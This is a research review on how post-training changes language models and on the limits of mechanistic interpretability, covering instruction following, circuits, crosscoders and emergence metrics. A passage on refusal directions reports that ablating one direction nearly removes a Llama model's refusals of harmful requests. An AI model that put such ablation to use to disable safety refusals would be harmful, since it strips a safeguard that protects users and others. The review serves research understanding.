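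In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared chat models with their base models token by token. A chat model wrote an answer, and at each position the base model ranked the possible next tokens, given the request and the answer so far. Across 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose rankings differed most between the two models were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer. The team also found that a prompt with three well-styled examples could make a strong base model about as good an assistant as its tuned version.

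The token comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words. After "Thank you for asking! The", the text is clearly an answer, and the base model only has to continue it. If the base model generated the whole response itself, its text would soon diverge from the chat model's. If its first choice matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time at every position independently, it would write the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time.

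### Measuring adaptation in bits

The hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its critics and defenders have tested different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a length. The complexity of a task *T* at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

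$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, some examples to train the model on, or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

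On the school maths set GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

The team then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The table gives the best score across all the program lengths they tried. In the second test, IFEval, software can check whether a model followed the instructions.

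| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B, pretrained | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B, post-trained | 82.8% | 70.5% |

Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and one of about 25 million bits for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. Post-training included training data for both benchmarks, which they say could partly explain why such short programs were enough.

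SmolLM3's scores fit the hypothesis less well. None of the programs the team tried got the pretrained model near 82.8% in maths, although some were gigabytes long. Its post-training must have supplied something these programs did not, even if that was only more training on maths.

Program length is also a poor guide to how much changes inside a model. A program containing a few training examples is short, but running it can alter every weight. The measure also ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible game would be short, but no computer could finish running it. A short program therefore doesn't prove that the skill was already in the model. The redefined hypothesis also requires the task to be complex without the model, and the team could not measure that complexity.

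An earlier critique by Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a higher target score may simply need a longer program. Their curves show how much information it takes to reach a given score, but not whether tuning is superficial, because the paper sets no limit on what counts as a short program.

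### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what a model needs from its tuning data by leaving parts of it out. In a method they call response tuning, they replaced every instruction in Zhou and colleagues' dataset with an empty string and kept the 1,030 responses. The model therefore saw good responses, but not the requests they answered.

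A language model compared each model's responses with those of a model given ordinary instruction tuning, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons, while its base model won 2.4%. Response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%, and its base model won 4.7%. Some training responses begin by restating the request, which could have taught the models the link between requests and responses that response tuning leaves out, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo's result almost unchanged.

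*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim) also found that models trained only on responses could handle a wide range of instructions. When the training responses included suitable refusals, the models could also recognise and reject unsafe requests.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that pretraining already teaches a model which response belongs to which instruction, but that other text is still more probable than any good response. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model assigns another recipe request 1,000 times the probability of the right recipe, and the right recipe 100 times the probability of a good answer to some unrelated question. If tuning makes all good answers 10,000 times as probable relative to other text, the right recipe becomes the most probable of the three, and tuning never had to teach the model that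 the recipe goes with the request.

To check this, they measured how often a model gives the right response a higher probability than a response to another, randomly chosen instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. This supports the explanation, but a model can easily pass the test by matching topics. For example, a tiramisu recipe shares words with a request for one, while an answer about US states doesn't. The result therefore doesn't show that a base model represents the request as something to carry out.

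### Poems, chess and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model only needs to learn what good responses look like in general. They fine-tuned on a single narrow task, where the training responses would be bad answers to most requests. They also tried three hand-written rules with no training. The table shows win rates against ordinary instruction tuning.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
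|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained on responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Trained on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | Not reported |

A model trained only to write poems answered a question about how US states got their names in prose. The maths-trained model also gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, though it often added the four hash marks and a number that end every solution in its training data. Only the chess-trained model kept to its task, producing chess moves for almost any request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because chess games begin in few ways.

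The last phase of training therefore didn't determine how the models would respond to other requests. Training on poems doesn't reward a model for writing recipes, and a model that answered every request in verse would have done just as well on the training data.

The rules work on the output probabilities. For each possible next word *w* after the text *x*, the program multiplies the base model's probability by one from the rules, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

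$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the response as it gets longer. The second penalises tokens already used in the response. The third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, whatever the request. For example, it lowers the probabilities of "I" and "We" because base models often use them to begin a mistaken refusal. It also greatly lowers the probability of the angle bracket that opens a new turn in the prompt format.

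Suppose the base model gives that bracket a probability of 60%, "The" 30% and "I" 10%. A rule that lowers the bracket's score by 3 divides its weight by *e*³, or about 20. After rescaling, "The" has a probability of about 70%, and the model begins an answer. Without the rule about ending, the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%. Without the penalty on repetition, it fell to 14.3%, and without the word changes, it fell to 16.3%.

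Lin and colleagues' token counts could not show how hard it is to work out which tokens to change. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which of its moves to change. For instruction following, a few fixed adjustments that don't depend on the request produce some of the behavior.

### A new behaviour from the same network

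The rules don't change the weights, so given the same text, the network computes the same activations with or without them. They only change which token is chosen, and that token then becomes part of the network's input. Both systems therefore have the same circuits, although someone comparing their outputs might well conclude that the one with the rules had acquired a circuit for recognising requests.

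A small change in probability can produce such a difference. Suppose a base model assigns 51% probability to continuing with another request and 49% to starting an answer, and always picks the more probable option. A shift of two percentage points would then make it answer. A behavioural test would record a failure turning into a success, even though the base model may already have been close to answering.

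The experiment shows that a model can start answering requests without a large internal change, though ordinary instruction tuning may still make a large one. The rule-based system lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, and some of its answers were coherent but not very helpful. The researchers also chose the rules after seeing how base models go wrong, so they supplied some of the knowledge of what an answer needs.

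The result is also harder to interpret because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, so a "base" model may already have had some instruction tuning. OLMo-7B's developers did not intentionally include such data, which makes its results better evidence. But ordinary web text still contains many questions with answers, including the kinds of pages from which Zhou and colleagues took most of their examples.

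### Attention to instruction words

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of it fine-tuned on conversations, to see what ordinary instruction tuning changes inside the network. For each pair of prompt and response words, they estimated how far the response word's probability would fall without the prompt word. They combined these estimates into a score that is high when a prompt word influences many parts of the response.

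Instruction words scored higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three datasets, for example 1.56 against 1.27 on Zhou and colleagues' test prompts. Within Vicuna, they also scored higher when the model had followed the instruction than when it hadn't. However, each model was scored on its own response. If LLaMA copies out an email that it was asked to analyse, its words will depend more on the email than on the instruction. The higher scores could therefore be a result of following the instruction rather than the cause. Scoring both models on the same response would have helped to separate these possibilities.

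Wu and colleagues also used the weights to list pairs of words that each attention head connects. In the first eight layers, about 66% of the heads that changed for a typical instruction verb, such as "write" or "classify", gained word pairs involving it. For common verbs in general, the figure was 50%, which means there was no overall trend. The feed-forward blocks changed less. The share of their main directions that seemed useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, while the share that seemed useful for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The team did not test whether altering any of these components would stop the model from following instructions, so the changes are only possible mechanisms for instruction following.

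### Knowledge, truth and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports intervention experiments. It compares base models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and with fully post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

For factual knowledge, they gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced its activations at one position and layer with those from a true statement about Paris. They considered a location important if this moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". Across seven datasets, the maps of important locations in Llama 3.1 8B and its fully post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher, though the team had set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing them, which would hide small differences. When they patched activations between models, those from the base model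 nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add some that the base model can't use.

Post-training also preserved the direction that separates true from false statements. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations switched its judgments of whether statements were true about as well as adding the post-trained model's own direction. On statements about cities, the effects were 0.90 and 0.88 respectively, where 1 would be a complete switch.

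Refusal was different. The researchers found a refusal direction in each version of Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They then removed or added these directions in the fully post-trained model and counted responses that began with a refusal:

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
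|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The fully post-trained model | 1% | 100% |
| The supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

So the post-trained model's refusals depend on a direction that the base model's direction can't replace. But adding the base model's direction to the supervised fine-tuned model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, which suggests that the later stages of post-training changed refusal further.

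Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which a refusal direction from a post-trained model also made its base model refuse. The base model could respond to this direction even though it didn't produce it in the same form itself. Ward and colleagues found roughly the reverse for backtracking, where the base model had a usable direction but didn't respond to it. Saying that a base model "already had" a behavior can therefore mean that it had the signal or that it could respond to the signal, and an experiment on one doesn't establish the other.

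Du and colleagues left instruction following to future work because they found it hard to define and to test in a base model. Todd and colleagues' function vectors can make a model perform a single task, such as finding antonyms, but that isn't the same as making it treat any request as something to answer. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) applies a related idea to a different problem, keeping models from losing abilities when they are trained on one task after another.

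### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

Crosscoders allow a broader search for differences between a base model and its tuned version, because researchers don't have to choose a behaviour in advance. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations together. For a given piece of text, each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model. If the direction in the base model has zero length, tuning appears to have created the feature.

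*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that many features that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were artefacts of the method. The standard method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak but real direction in the base model to nothing. It can also miss a concept that the base model represents through a combination of other features. For instance, it might describe polite refusals with one feature in the chat model but with separate features for politeness and refusal in the base model.

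To detect this, they took each supposedly new feature's direction in the chat model, *d*, and its strength on each text, *f*(*x*), and found the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations *h*:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d - h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first result by the second. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model failed checks of this kind. A different training method, which keeps only the strongest features and has no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem.

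The features that passed responded to false information, personal questions, several kinds of refusal, and the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The study also found that features specific to the chat model helped to close the gap between the two models' predictions, so they affect behaviour. The turn-marker features are perhaps the least surprising, since a base model gains little from representing a format that is rare in its training data. The study covers one layer of one small model, but its warning applies to all such comparisons, because the same two networks can appear to differ by thousands of concepts or by far fewer depending on how the tool was trained.

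### Instruction following from consistent text

Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, try to derive instruction following from pretraining text, without any tuning. They assume that paragraphs in the training data don't contradict themselves, and they call a response acceptable exactly when the instruction, input and response together contain no contradiction. A perfect language model never writes contradictory text, so it always gives an acceptable response. Chiang and Yogatama call this step trivial.

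The theory depends heavily on what counts as a contradiction. When asked to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 might respond with a request to explain gravity. The second request doesn't contradict the first, so it would be acceptable by the theory's definition, even though this is the failure that instruction tuning corrects. The theory may explain why a model that is already answering gives a relevant and correct answer, but not why it answers at all. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest a similar division, since their base models could usually distinguish responses that fitted a request from those that didn't, but rarely produced a fitting response.

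The framework does more for in-context learning, where the examples show the model that an answer comes next. Suppose the examples use "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones. If *z*\* is this hidden assignment of meanings, then under further assumptions the average log probability of the right labels over *T* examples is at least

$$\frac{1}{T}\log p(z^*).$$

If the model initially gives this assignment a probability of one in 1,000, its average loss is at most 0.69 over ten examples and 0.07 over a hundred. Unlike Xie and colleagues' theory, this bound doesn't require text to come from a hidden Markov model. For instructions unlike any in training, Chiang and Yogatama also assume that a finite set of basic concepts and logical rules can express the meaning of every sentence. A model that had learned to reason with these could handle a new instruction, but the assumption doesn't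 show that training on text will produce such a model. Chiang and Yogatama did find that transformers trained on an artificial language of 100 symbols, with documents built from logical proofs, learned to classify from examples in the prompt.

### How far the projection view holds

Hewitt and colleagues' rules produce basic instruction following by changing what the whole system computes, but they are a short program outside the network. They are therefore a counterexample to any general version of the projection view, which traces a new capability to a change inside the model. Training on poems, maths solutions or responses without requests also produces the behaviour to some degree, so there may be no single internal change that all instruction-following models share.

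Refusal fits the view much better. Removing one direction from a post-trained Llama model almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's version of that direction hardly affected them. The new behaviour depends on an internal change that researchers have at least partly located and tested. People commonly use "instruction following" to cover both answering most requests and declining a few, but a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

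## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Hewitt and colleagues' three rules and ordinary fine-tuning can both make a base model answer requests, but in very different ways. Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same capacity. Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the argument is that if several distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind can't be identical to any one of them. By the same reasoning, in-context learning can't be identical to the operation of induction heads, because some networks learn in context without them.

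Non-identifiability is a separate problem, because several incompatible descriptions can fit all the evidence about even a single trained network.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One circuit computes XOR with an EITHER unit, which turns on when at least one bit is 1, and a BOTH unit, which turns on when both are. It outputs 1 when EITHER is on and BOTH is off. Another circuit computes XOR with an A-ONLY unit, which turns on when only *a* is 1, and a B-ONLY unit, which turns on when only *b* is 1. It outputs 1 when one of these units is on.

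The intact circuits give the same output for all four possible inputs, so no functional test can distinguish them. Holding one unit at 0 can, because it causes different errors (in bold):

| *a*, *b* | Intact | Without EITHER | Without BOTH | Without A-ONLY | Without B-ONLY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** | 1 |
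| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

If removing a unit makes the circuit fail only on 1, 1, that unit was BOTH.

The errors also depend on what "removing" means. If we hold EITHER at 1 instead of 0, the circuit fails only on 0, 0. Researchers face the same choice in a language model, where they can replace an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results of activation patching can vary with this choice and with the measure of success.

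The example is also easy because each unit has a known role. In a trained network, researchers have to work out which units matter and what each one represents, and there may be many ways to do so.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways:

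- **From circuit to algorithm.** They ran each subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly, of which there were 85. Then they tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons that fed into it. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings.
- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a group's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements in the network between them.

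One circuit can have many readings because activations are numbers, and the researcher has to decide which values count as "on". Suppose two neurons both have the activation *a* + *b*, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each neuron is an EITHER unit if 1 and 2 count as on, and a BOTH unit if only 2 does. We can label the first neuron EITHER and the second BOTH, or the reverse, and later layers can compute XOR from the two labels in both cases.

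As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The 85 circuits are a smaller problem than the number suggests, because a subnetwork passes if it can compute XOR alone, even if the full network normally relies on other parts. Some of the 85 may also differ only in a connection that has very little effect. The two different algorithms that passed the replacement test are more worrying, because that test intervenes on the intact network. But XOR has only four inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong algorithm could fail. A richer task would have more such cases, which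 may be why training on several gates left fewer explanations.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why. They also found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to expect false explanations in large models, since the chance of finding one that happens to fit grows with the number of candidates. It describes "identifiability", a term from statistics, as only an analogy here until someone formulates interpretability as a statistical problem.

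### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a richer test, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small transformers learn to do this in at least two ways. Both place the numbers around a circle, and a 12-hour dial can illustrate how they differ.

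To add 10 and 3 on a clock face, the Clock algorithm adds their angles. 300° plus 90° is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between 10 and 3. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while Pizza requires only absolute values, which a feed-forward block can easily compute.

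Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The algorithms therefore give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other.

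Trained networks use several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each, so one circle can compensate where another fails. The team therefore removed all but one circle. In a network that always gave both numbers equal attention, accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between *a* and *b*, as Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a standard transformer, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

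Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention was learnable. Networks learned the Clock algorithm instead of Pizza once that amount passed a threshold, which was higher in wider networks. The task and objective stayed the same, so the architecture seemed to determine which algorithm a network learned. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the team left the rest for future work.

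Later studies dispute that there are two mechanisms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks, grouping neurons that use the same circle. Both kinds of network represented pairs of numbers in nearly the same way, as the filled disc that Pizza's midpoints form. Even a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released did this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

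McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had made the milder claim that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a range of possible answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups respond to.

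Whether these networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on the level of description. They all combine partial clues until one answer stands out, but the two that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely behaved differently when reduced to one circle. The newer evidence makes it doubtful that this difference reflects two separate algorithms, though a full account would still have to explain it.

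### Circuits that change with the dataset

In language models, researchers usually look for a circuit by choosing prompts for a task, scoring each connection by its average effect on the answers, and keeping the most important ones. This gives one circuit per dataset, even if the model processes some of the prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it does. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

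$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* is the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one. *G* is the full model, *C* is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model without any of it. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the behaviour. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on addition, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an equal mixture of the two:

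| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for the mixture of the two tasks is faithful to both, but nearly all its connections come from the circuits for the separate tasks. So high faithfulness isn't evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

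The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

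The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. The circuits also kept only 5% of the model's connections, so a shared mechanism could fail to transfer if the search left out connections that matter little for one variant but more for another.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about copying in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used Niu and colleagues' test with repeated random tokens, on which Pythia models were less accurate for rare tokens. The models might process rare tokens with a different circuit, so the researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands. In each of five models, they searched for circuits three times in each band and three times in a control sample, which gave 75 circuits.

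The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches in the same band gave different circuits that did the same job, so the differences between bands came at least partly from the search.

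To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determined whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. They note that they could have missed very small differences between bands, or differences within a component.

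The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts. One of their four tasks was also a copying task, and its circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs. Both studies also show that comparing lists of connections is a poor test, so it is better to run each circuit on the other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits that transferred both ways shared about as many connections as those that transferred only one way.

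### When gradual progress looks like a jump

Researchers often infer a new mechanism from a sudden rise in a test score. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the test gives credit only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*:

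| *p* | Average loss per token if each token has probability *p* | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

If *p* rises steadily with model size, the score stays near zero across many sizes and then climbs steeply, even without a sudden change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark has the same effect, because it turns a gradual change in an underlying score into a change from failure to success.

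Smooth metrics can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, a smooth metric that Schaeffer and colleagues used. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct a quarter of the time. A model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. Changes like this could make the score improve smoothly while the ability itself appears suddenly.

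Berti and colleagues reject the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric, because performance still jumps on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task, the loss on individual output tokens stayed flat and then dropped, and one drop coincided with two attention heads learning which input bits to read. Averaging can hide such changes. If ten models each improve suddenly but at different points in training, their average score rises gradually.

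*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in mechanism. Whether accuracy jumps or rises smoothly is therefore only weak evidence for or against the projection view.

### How researchers can narrow the candidates

Well-chosen interventions can rule out many explanations, particularly in combination. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a brain area in mice that were preparing a movement. The area's activity recovered quickly when they silenced it in one half of the brain, but did not recover in time when they silenced it in both. So either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone would not have shown. Removing attention heads separately and then together can similarly reveal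 whether they back each other up.

Interventions can also exaggerate a component's role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing and disturbs other regions that depend on it, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Ablating an attention head in a trained model resembles the temporary silencing because the rest of the network is not trained further to adapt to the loss.

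Testing predictions about new cases also helps, if the candidate mechanisms would give different results. The Pizza algorithm, unlike Clock, should fail on numbers on opposite sides of the circle, but nobody had a particular reason to test those numbers before considering Pizza. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make a similar point about using language models to explain human thinking. A model can match people's overall scores but fail in the conditions that separate two theories, so they recommend testing those conditions and comparing several models.

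Some candidate mechanisms will survive every test, but for some purposes we don't need to choose between them. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is showing how to change or control a behaviour. A researcher who only wants to switch off a model's refusals needs a direction that does so reliably, and may not care which attention heads produce it. Predicting whether the model will refuse an unfamiliar kind of request requires knowing more about the mechanism, because explanations that agree on every case so far may disagree on the new one.

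Multiple realizability doesn't make a network's internals irrelevant either. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) explains this with chess. People can play with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so no particular material or shape makes something a pawn. But an observer who didn't know the rules could still guess from the identical pieces in the front row that they all move alike. In the same way, an induction head's attention pattern is a clue to the rule it follows, even though another network might carry out that rule without attention.

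### Checks for a claim about mechanism

The following checks draw on the experiments above and on the principles of Hu and colleagues, who don't expect one study to cover everything. A claim that fails a check may still be true in a weaker form.

1. **Is the change in capability real?** A claimed jump should also appear on a suitable continuous measure, on individual examples, and with differently worded prompts.
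2. **Does the result depend on the method?** Researchers should try more than one kind of intervention, since even editing a written step and patching its activations gave different figures. Random components and untrained networks are useful controls.
3. **Is this the right kind of part?** A method that examines attention heads can only find attention heads. The behaviour may depend on a direction spread across many heads, or on a few neurons.
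4. **Does the model use the information?** Millière and Buckner compare decoding to throwing block letters into a pond. One might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but this doesn't mean the pond represents it.
5. **What does the part do?** A claim should predict a particular error. "The network needs this unit" fits every unit in the XOR example, but only BOTH produces a single error on 1, 1.
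6. **How do the parts work together?** Removing them separately and together can show whether they form a chain or replace one another, and whether a visible circuit is also load-bearing.
7. **What would a rival explanation predict?** If two descriptions predict the same result for every possible experiment, as when one attention sum counts as both gradient descent and a weighted vote, choosing between them adds nothing to the claim.
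8. **What stays the same elsewhere?** Researchers should repeat the search, run each circuit on prompts from the other datasets, and test models with other random initialisations. The individual heads may change while the algorithm stays the same.
9. **Did this mechanism give the model the capability?** Only a training experiment, such as Şahin and colleagues' removal of the reward for copying, can answer this.
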